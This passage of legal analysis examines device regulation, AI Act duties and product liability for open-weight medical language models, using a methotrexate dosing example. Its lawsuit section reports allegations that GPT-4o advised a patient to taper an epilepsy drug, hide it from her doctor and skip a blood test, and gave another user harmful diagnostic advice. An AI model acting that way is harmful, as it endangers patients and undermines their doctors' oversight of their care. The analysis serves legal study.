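In European law, the manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. A general model without a medical purpose has no device manufacturer, however well it answers medical questions. Whoever gives the software a medical purpose and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. These duties can apply even if the software is free, because the MDR covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. Whether a university's release counts as commercial activity is debatable. A research group has a good case that it does not if it shares files with other researchers, but a much weaker one if it promotes its model to win customers for a spin-off company.

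A later party can take on the manufacturer's duties by selling a device under its own name, changing its intended purpose or altering it enough to affect compliance. If a company sold an approved program for summarising referral letters and a distributor offered it to clinics for setting drug doses, the distributor would become the manufacturer. Further training could have the same result, since it can change behaviour that the first manufacturer had tested.

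The FDA takes a similar approach to products built on other companies' models. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not the general model alone. This suits Google, whose MedGemma terms forbid any use that could make Google the manufacturer. But it makes the start-up responsible for training that it did not do and may know little about.

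As a partial remedy, the FDA has suggested that a model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, and a device maker could refer to that file, with permission, in its own application. Filing would not authorise the model, and device makers would still have to show that their products are safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. A start-up could therefore be held responsible for a model without having seen the developer's file. For a fully open model, much of this information would already be public.

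Hospitals can also make devices. The MDR lets a health institution build one for its own patients without the usual outside assessment if the device meets the general safety requirements. The hospital must also have a suitable quality system, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use, and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records might qualify. But the hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity. It could therefore lose the exemption by giving the tool to a neighbouring hospital or publishing it, which discourages the sharing that makes open models useful to hospitals.

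American law has no direct equivalent for hospitals. It exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice. This exemption fits a doctor with a modified model on her office computer better than a hospital network with thousands of staff.

### Whether open models are a better base for a device

Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert (2024) argue in *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open* that medicine must build on transparent models that the makers of medical tools can control. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* cites them for the view that open models offer the most viable route to device approval, because they give a manufacturer more control over the design, the source of the training data and the updates.

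The argument about updates is strong. A manufacturer has to show that the product it tested is the product it sells, which is difficult if another company can change the underlying model overnight. The FDA asked in its discussion paper how manufacturers should detect such changes. A start-up with its own copy of the weights does not have this problem.

A device maker can inspect the training data of a fully open model, but not of most open-weight models. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a device maker may be unable to see in someone else's model, including its training, its limitations and how its developer evaluated it. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but Meta has not published the text it used to train them.

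Onitiu and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that a general-purpose model is not confined to one intended use. Suppose a manufacturer designs its lung tool to help general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 with symptoms of cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer in an X-ray, and another gets an answer when he asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The tool is now being used for patients with other lung diseases, whose risks the manufacturer never estimated.

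The wording of a question can change the model's answer, and a doctor who already suspects cancer may word the question to reflect that suspicion. Fine-tuning that reduces one hazard can create another. The manufacturer cannot estimate the risk of invented answers from the intended use alone, so it has to keep checking for them once the tool is in use. Onitiu and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to consider who might use the model, what those people might ask and how the model might fail before settling on a purpose that the evidence can support.

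These objections apply equally to closed models, so they do not refute the claim that open models are a better base. But they suggest that open models may still be a poor base, because freezing a model's weights does not limit what a patient can ask it.

A recent FDA clearance suggests a way to handle the objection. When the Weissman experiment appeared in 2025, the FDA had not authorised any language model for decision support. It cleared UpDoc, software that helps manage insulin, on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company describes it as the first cleared software device to use patient-facing language models. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that one part of UpDoc talks with the patient and records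 blood sugar, meals and symptoms, while a separate part carries out a physician's dosing instructions.

This design prevents the model from making the most dangerous decision, and it would work with open or closed weights. It also greatly limits what people can ask, and the freedom to ask anything is what attracts them to a general model.

### How far a "research only" label protects a releaser

A releaser who wants to avoid becoming a manufacturer will usually write "for research only" or "not for clinical use" on the model card. This label is good evidence of the releaser's intent if everything else it does is consistent with the label, but much weaker evidence if it also promotes the model for treating patients. In the EU, promotional material helps define a product's intended purpose. In 2013 the FDA warned makers of laboratory tests that a "research use only" label would not protect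 them if their advertising or conduct showed that they intended clinical use.

The releasers discussed earlier differ in how likely they are to count as makers of a medical device. DoctorGPT's developer promised everyone a private doctor, which is plainly a medical purpose, and a later disclaimer would not have changed that. Google and EPFL each give a warning but also describe clinical uses. Google can reply that it is describing what developers might build, and that they will have to validate it.

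EPFL's position seems the most defensible of the three. Its weights are not a finished product, and a research group needs to be able to explain how its work might eventually be used. If one paragraph about hoped-for uses made a university a device manufacturer, universities would probably publish fewer models, or describe them too vaguely for anyone to judge. The label should stop protecting releasers once they invite patients to use the model or tell clinics that it is ready.

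Martin and Peile (2026) make a similar argument about a hosted product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. They contend that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, that it lacks real safeguards against large-scale use in other ways, and that the FDA should regulate it as a device. OpenAI could obey an order to add safeguards, but a university could not add them to copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

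### The makers in the methotrexate example

The company that released the general model made no medical claims, so it is not a device manufacturer in either system, even if the mistake about daily doses was in the model's weights from the start.

Whether the university is a manufacturer depends on what it wrote about the model. If it said the model was for research and wrote nothing to contradict that, it is probably not a manufacturer either. In that case, the patient who ran the model on her laptop followed advice from software that had no manufacturer. Device law did not require anyone to test the software for her use, and it does not require anyone to report her injury. If the university's page had invited people to ask about their medicines, she could reasonably argue that the university had released a device.

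The start-up is almost certainly the manufacturer of its app in both the United States and the EU, because the app gives patients specific treatment advice. If the start-up put the app on the market without the necessary authorisation, it broke the law before the model gave any wrong answer. Proper risk management would have covered the risk of a patient taking a weekly drug every day, since drug regulators had published warnings about this error. The start-up could then have taken the dosing schedule from the patient's prescription, much as UpDoc relies on a physician's instructions, and used the model only to explain the schedule.

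The clinic is not the manufacturer if it offers the app as supplied. In the EU, it could become the manufacturer by putting its own name on the app, unless the two had agreed that the start-up would remain responsible and be named on the label. In the United States, hospitals and outpatient treatment centres must report a serious injury from a device to its manufacturer within ten working days, but doctors' offices are exempt. Whether the start-up hears of the patient's injury in time to warn others may therefore depend on which kind of clinic she attends.

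## The European Union's AI Act and product liability rules for open models

In the European Union, a medical app built on an open model may be subject to the AI Act of 2024 and the new Product Liability Directive as well as device law. The AI Act imposes duties on those who make or use AI, mostly to prevent harm. The directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, determines who must compensate a person injured by a defective product. Both laws make an exception for free and open-source releases, but on different conditions, so a company that gives a model away may qualify for only one of the exceptions.

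The AI Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI, mainly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
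| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so it is among the older models that the European Commission gives until August 2027.

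### What an open general-purpose model escapes

The AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the apps and services that people build with models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much computing. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that amount. A medical language model can usually still write a letter or summarise a news story, so it probably counts as general-purpose.

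The AI Act places its duties for models on the provider, the person or body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A developer that is outside the EU or gives its model away can still be a provider, but only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity. A university that shares weights only for research may therefore not be a provider.

Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. An open release is exempt from both documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and information about the architecture must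 be public. The copyright policy and training summary are still compulsory.

A medical start-up would miss the second duty most, because it is meant to inform companies that build on a model about what the model can and cannot do. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that openness makes such documentation unnecessary. That is reasonable for a model like MeditronFO, whose makers publish their data and their audit, but much less so when a developer publishes only the weights and a short model card, since a start-up cannot tell from the weights which tests the model failed. The training summary is unlikely to help much either. It might show that the developer used medical websites, but it would hardly show that one page gave the wrong dosing interval.

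The exemption does not apply to a model that presents "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as presenting systemic risk. In either case, the provider must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents, even if the licence is open.

### When charging money ends the exemption

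A provider also loses the exemption by making money from the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes a dual licence, under which researchers use the model free but businesses pay. Requiring personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the provider uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. The preamble to the Act also lists paid technical support and other paid services connected with the software. Posting a model on an open repository does not count as making money from it.

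It is unclear whether MedGemma counts as open-source under these rules. Google charges nothing for the weights, but developers must log in to Hugging Face to get them, which may matter depending on what Google does with their details. Google's terms also forbid some uses and let it end the licence, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be free to use and modify the model.

If MedGemma is outside the exemption, Google has to give documentation to the start-ups that build on it, which would partly make up for the risk Google passes to them. Start-ups that build on a model under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence would have no right to such documentation.

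### The one-third threshold, worked through

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model could also become a provider. To avoid imposing the full duties on everyone who adapts a model, the European Commission set a threshold. Its *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. The example below assumes a 70-billion-parameter model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. It also assumes a medical fine-tune the size of MeditronFO's, with 533,888 examples averaging 1,000 tokens, and one pass through the data that updates all the weights.

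The original training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tune uses about 534 million tokens and takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (534 × 10⁶), or about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The university would have to do more than 9,000 times as much training to become a provider.

| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
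|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Continued pretraining on 40.7 billion tokens, the size of Meditron's collection of research articles | 40.7 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Medical fine-tune | 534 million | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |

The assumed length of the examples could be wrong, but an estimate based on GPU time gives a similar result. EPFL needed 199 GPU-hours to train its largest model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per GPU, that is about 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This excludes the computing used to produce the examples, but even if that took a hundred times as much as the fine-tuning, the total would be only about 1% of the threshold.

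Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the ratio of tokens matters. To cross the threshold, a university would need to train the model on another five trillion tokens, more than 120 times the number in Meditron's research articles, and hardly any medical project will come close to that.

An exception applies when a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the modifier must then use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 79 billion tokens reaches the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and two passes through Meditron's articles would be enough. A university could therefore become a provider mainly because the company that released the general model did not disclose its training figures.

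A modifier that crosses the compute threshold has to document only its own changes, including the new training data. For a medical fine-tune, this documentation would be useful and require modest effort, which makes the high threshold harder to justify in medicine. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. EPFL's training made one model much worse at following instructions while using a tiny fraction of the compute that would have made EPFL a provider.

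The Commission can reply that people publish thousands of fine-tuned models, most of which nobody uses for anything important, and that other rules apply once someone turns one into a medical product. That is a fair answer for the app in the methotrexate example, but it does not help a patient who downloads the fine-tuned model herself.

### When a medical system is high-risk

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess the device before sale. An app that recommends treatment will usually meet this test. Publishing the app as open source does not change this, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

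From 2 August 2028, the provider of such an app will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Many of these duties overlap with medical device law. The July amendments therefore require the Commission to decide by August 2027 where existing product rules already give equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties need not apply. The separate proposal to amend the medical device rules could change the overlap again.

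An app already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A start-up that launches in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties by not changing the design significantly, which gives it a reason to keep an old model with known mistakes. Device law would still require it to deal with dangerous mistakes. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

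### How duties move along the supply chain

A company that gives an AI system a new medical purpose, and so makes it high-risk, becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for tests, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A label such as "not for clinical use" could therefore excuse the original provider from telling a start-up what it knows about the system's failures. This seems the wrong incentive, because a start-up that ignores the label still needs that information to protect its patients.

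Those rules concern complete systems, such as a chatbot with an interface. A bare model falls under another part of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. The July amendments also made breaches punishable by fines.

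The requirement for a written agreement appears to conflict with Article 53, which excuses an open model's provider from giving documentation to the companies that build on it. The two can be reconciled if the agreement is an extra duty that applies only to high-risk products. But a start-up that downloads a university's model has no written agreement beyond the licence, and a university with thousands of downloads can't negotiate with each start-up. The most practical solution would be a standard information sheet that the university publishes with the model and incorporates into the licence. It is not yet clear whether regulators will accept one.

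### Who must report serious incidents

Under the AI Act, the releaser of an open model must report an injury only if the model is classed as having systemic risk. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model in the worked example was trained on 15 trillion tokens and would need about 24 trillion to reach that threshold.

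The provider of a high-risk system must normally report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, and sooner if someone dies. For medical devices, however, the AI Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Physical injuries are reported through the device reporting system. A hospital or clinic that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident first to the provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authorities.

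The AI Office receives the reports if the same company or group built both the model and the high-risk system, but medical devices are again an exception. So if Google made its own device from MedGemma, it would report an injury to a national device authority. None of these rules requires anyone to inform the university whose model gave the bad answer. The start-up's written agreement with its supplier could fill this gap with a promise to exchange reports.

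### Software as a product

The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to damages, so she would have to rely on national law or on the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It settles a long dispute by counting software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and treats the developer as a manufacturer.

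The new rules apply to products first supplied after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old law covered only products supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this on 7 May. Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December, so the copies it supplied that week come under the old law, which does not mention software. It is unclear whether a copy downloaded in 2027 is a new product or part of the December release.

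A defendant may argue that a model's answer is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

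The methotrexate error is also a mistake about time, but the patient can convincingly reply that the newspaper only printed words somebody had written, whereas the app produced its advice by running. The Directive's preamble states that software can cause damage "through its execution" and lists AI systems among its examples. The argument against liability is stronger for a bare file of weights, which does nothing until other software runs it. But the Directive includes intangible items among the components of a product, and a court would probably see little sense in covering an app but not the part that produces its answers.

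### What makes a medical model defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can be expected to use and misuse it. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a start-up could not avoid liability by printing "not medical advice" under an answer that tells a patient how many tablets to take. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

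The product liability rules don't set an acceptable error rate for language models, but a court would probably tolerate fewer mistakes in an app for drug doses than in a general chatbot, because people expect more of a product they use for medicine. A patient could also rely on the rule that lets a court treat a product as defective if an identical one from the same production series has already proved defective. Copies of the same model weights are exactly identical, unlike most physical products, but fine-tuning a copy changes its weights.

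Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For products that remain under the manufacturer's control, that knowledge includes what is learned after release, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A start-up that runs an app could therefore be liable for a danger discovered after launch. It is less certain how this applies to open weights, since a releaser can offer a new version but cannot install it. The Directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates.

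### Free software and the companies that build on it

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Directive normally excludes supply by non-profit organisations and posting on open repositories, unless these are part of a commercial activity. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

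A start-up that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it, while the university that gave it away is not. This puts the cost on the party that chose to use the model for patients and can insure against the risk. But the start-up cannot use the Directive to recover anything from the university, even if the university's training caused the mistake. The start-up therefore has good reason to prefer models with published data and to test them thoroughly.

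If the supplier of the model is also a business, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. A small software company can agree in a contract with the manufacturer that uses its software that the manufacturer will waive this right. The supplier can also defend itself by proving that the fault lies in the design of the finished app, for instance because the start-up's software cut the word "weekly" from a correct answer.

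### Evidence and presumptions

The patient has to prove her claim, but much of the evidence may be in the start-up's logs. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to compile the material and present it in a form she can understand.

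The disclosure rule applies to defendants, so if the university is outside the Directive, the patient must use national procedure to get its private records. If the model is fully open, her expert can download the training data without asking.

The Directive also lets her rely on several presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible medical example |
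|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The start-up refuses to hand over its logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | The app skipped the assessment that device law requires |
| An obvious malfunction causes injury in ordinary use | A defect | Arguably, an app tells a patient to take a weekly drug every day |
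| The product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect | A causal link | A patient is poisoned after following the wrong schedule |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can explain how the model arrived at its answer |

Of the Product Liability Directive's presumptions, the one for technically complex cases matters most for language models. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that a patient need not explain how an AI system works. She still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A bad outcome after using an app would not be enough, but a screenshot of the app recommending a harmful daily dose would be.

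### A company that gives its weights away

The hardest case is a company that publishes weights for free, restricts their use and benefits because the weights attract customers to its other products. MedGemma fits this description fairly well, since Google also offers it through its paid cloud service.

The company would argue that it sells nothing, that anyone can download the files from an open repository, and that the EU wrote the exclusion to protect innovation and research. It could add that liability might discourage it from releasing medical models at all.

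There are two objections to treating this release as excluded from the Directive. First, a licence that bans certain uses is hard to reconcile with the freedom to use the software that the Directive describes, and many companies that publish weights do not publish the training code. Second, the Directive covers products that a company supplies free in the course of a commercial activity, such as the sponsoring campaign mentioned in its preamble. Giving weights away to attract cloud customers looks much the same.

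The second objection seems stronger, because it would still apply if the company switched to the Apache 2.0 licence. No court has decided the point, and companies publish models for many reasons, including research and reputation. A company whose paid products are unrelated to the model would have a better case for the exclusion than one that sells access to the same model.

| Release | AI Act: free of the documentation duties? | Product Liability Directive: outside its scope? |
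|---|---|---|
| University, permissive licence, no commercial activity | Yes; may have no provider duties at all | Probably |
| Company, permissive licence, free weights that attract customers | Probably | Doubtful |
| Company, free weights with use restrictions | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Company, payment required for business use | No | No |

Even if the Directive applied, the patient would still have to show that the model itself was defective, so the company would not be liable for every bad answer. The company could point out that it had published a base for further development and had told developers to validate it. This argument is much stronger for a model that needs further work before use than for one that answers patients' questions as soon as they download it.

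The Directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to an injured person. Google's exclusion of damages therefore could not defeat any claim the Directive allows the patient, though its indemnity could still apply between Google and the start-up.

### Which countries have passed the new rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven other states, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In September, Baird (2026) gave the same figures for finished and draft laws.

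The delay matters because a patient generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed its own law. In the meantime, a Spanish court would apply Spain's existing product liability law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. A patient who lost money because of the delay might also have a claim against the state, but she would have to bring a second lawsuit.

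The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose making it easier to invoke the presumption for cases that are difficult to prove. This would help patients harmed by language models, but it is uncertain whether the Directive permits it.

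### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive leaves negligence and other fault-based claims to national law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier to prove. Under it, courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. They could also, under certain conditions, have presumed that a defendant's failure to meet a duty of care caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

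The withdrawal matters most where strict liability does not apply. A patient who sues a university that carelessly published a dangerous model, or a clinic that ignored complaints about an app, must prove fault and causation under national rules, which vary widely. She might be able to prove that the university never searched its data for dangerous drugs, but not that a search would have prevented the answer she received. The proposed presumption addressed this kind of difficulty.

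The proposal's disclosure rules applied to high-risk systems, so they might not have covered a university that published only weights. For AI that was not high-risk, its presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Still, the people with the weakest claims under the new product rules would have gained the most from the proposal, which the Commission withdrew without offering a replacement.

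### The methotrexate example in the EU

Suppose the start-up launches its app in Hungary in 2027. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so the Act requires little of anyone in the chain. The company that made the general model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The university's fine-tune is far below the one-third threshold, so the university does not take on those duties. The start-up must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, but this would not prevent them from taking a wrong dose.

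The Product Liability Directive helps the patient much more. She can sue the start-up without proving carelessness, and if the app never went through the required device assessment, the court will probably presume that it was defective. Poisoning is a typical result of taking methotrexate daily, so the court should also presume that the defect caused her injury. The start-up has to pay even if the university introduced the error. It cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the clinic, but it may be able to by proving that the patient was at fault, perhaps because the pharmacy label told her to take the tablets once a week.

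If the start-up is bankrupt, the patient needs another defendant. The university is probably outside the Directive. She could sue the company that developed the general model if it released the weights as part of its business, but the company would not be liable if it proved that the mistake probably arose in the university's later training. A claim against the clinic would usually depend on negligence under Hungarian law. But if the start-up was outside the EU and the clinic brought the app into the EU, the clinic might count as the importer, which is strictly liable alongside the manufacturer.

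The patient who runs the university's model on her own laptop has no start-up or clinic to sue. She probably has no claim under the Directive unless the general model already contained the error and its maker released it commercially. She would have to prove that the university was negligent, without the help that the AI Liability Directive might have given her. If she had instead downloaded a model directly from a company that published it to support its business, the Directive might apply. The company could not then use the terms she accepted to exclude her claim, although it could argue that she was at fault for ignoring a clear warning. The Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover from anyone, but does not require them to.

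## Lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice, and how they would apply to an open model

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive for software, so American judges must apply rules that courts developed mainly for physical goods. Several patients and families are asking a San Francisco court to apply those rules to medical advice from ChatGPT. *AI in Health Care*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff on one of these cases, counts at least 24 suits against chatbot developers in the 18 months to mid-2026.

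The medical suits against OpenAI all concern a service OpenAI hosted. The company trained the model, wrote its standing instructions, ran the app and could withdraw it. With an open-weight model, several organisations may share those roles, so a claim that works against OpenAI may fail against a developer that only trained the model and published its weights.

### The suits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he started asking GPT-4o about his health in 2024, and its answers at first included advice to consult a doctor. He alleges that this advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. GPT-4o diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It advised him to stay in his recliner and not to consider his dizzy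 spells serious until he had eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, hours after GPT-4o had called a tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous", he went to hospital with blood clots in both lungs. He says his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

Four of Winters's eight claims allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o badly and failed to warn of its dangers. He pleads each fault as both strict liability and negligence. The other four concern unlicensed medical practice, unfair competition, privacy, and the conduct of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Winters accuses of cutting short the safety tests. His lawyers had made all of these claims except the privacy claim a month earlier for another client, in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

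OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should rely on it in place of professional care (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has grouped the Winters case with other suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases.

The most recent suit, like the methotrexate example, concerns a prescription drug. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy (Colliander (2026), in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the allegations her parents made when they sued on 27 October. According to the suit, she took 400 mg of lamotrigine a day and worried that it affected her speech while she was preparing for job interviews. Her parents allege that in January GPT-4o gave her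 a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died around 12 February.

The medical examiner gave the cause of her death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, but the claim that the plan contributed to it is only an allegation. Her parents report a lamotrigine level of 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, well below the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. This supports their account that she had nearly stopped taking the drug, but does not prove that stopping killed her, because people who take their medicine also die this way.

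Her parents' better argument is probably that GPT-4o helped her to stop taking the drug without a doctor and to hide that she was doing so. The schedule may not have been the main problem, because the drug's American label calls for a reduction over at least two weeks and the alleged plan was slower than that. A releaser that tested only whether its model gave a correct tapering schedule might have found nothing wrong.

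OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the alleged date of death. As of late October, no court had ruled on any of the parents' claims.

Two other suits make related allegations. In one, a man claims that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, and that this led to a crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In the other, the parents of Sam Nelson, a student, allege that he died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after following ChatGPT's advice about drugs (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*). OpenAI gave Bloomberg Law much the same reply about an earlier version (*OpenAI Hit With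 Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

### Whether a language model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI's lawyers can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) to argue that advice is not a product. In that case, two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that product liability covers a book as an object but not the ideas in it. The judges accepted that aeronautical charts are different because pilots use them as technical tools. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

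A patient could argue that a dosing app is more like a chart than a book, since it works out an instruction from the details she gives it. That argument is good for an app designed to give doses but weaker for a general model, whose maker never promised any particular result.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

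This distinction would help the releaser of an open model more than it would help OpenAI. Winters objects to many features of the ChatGPT app, including its memory of past conversations and a label saying only that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that he should check important information. He also says OpenAI could end conversations automatically, and did so for copyright requests but not for medical emergencies. A university that publishes weights supplies none of these features. But it influences how readily a model flatters or diagnoses people, because this behaviour comes largely from training.

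If the weights do count as a product, California law gives a patient two ways to prove that the design was defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), she can show either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or that the design caused her injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shi and colleagues roughly doubled one model's rate of safe answers by changing its medical training data, with almost no loss in its medical score. A patient's lawyers could argue that this was a safer design and that the university should have chosen it.

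A court may reject the product liability claims before reaching that point. In 2023 a California judge handling a large group of suits against social media companies rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. Other trial judges do not have to follow that decision, but it may explain why Winters's lawyers pleaded both product liability and negligence.

### Google's part in the Garcia case

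Garcia also sued Google, which did not run Character's app. The founders of Character Technologies had developed language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model, supplied computing power, and known of the dangers. The judge let her pursue Google as the maker of a component because she had alleged that it substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge also allowed her claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character's wrongdoing to proceed.

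At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 Character and Google reportedly settled with five families, so no jury decided what Google had done. The ruling shows that a claim against a model's supplier can survive a motion to dismiss, but California courts do not have to follow it.

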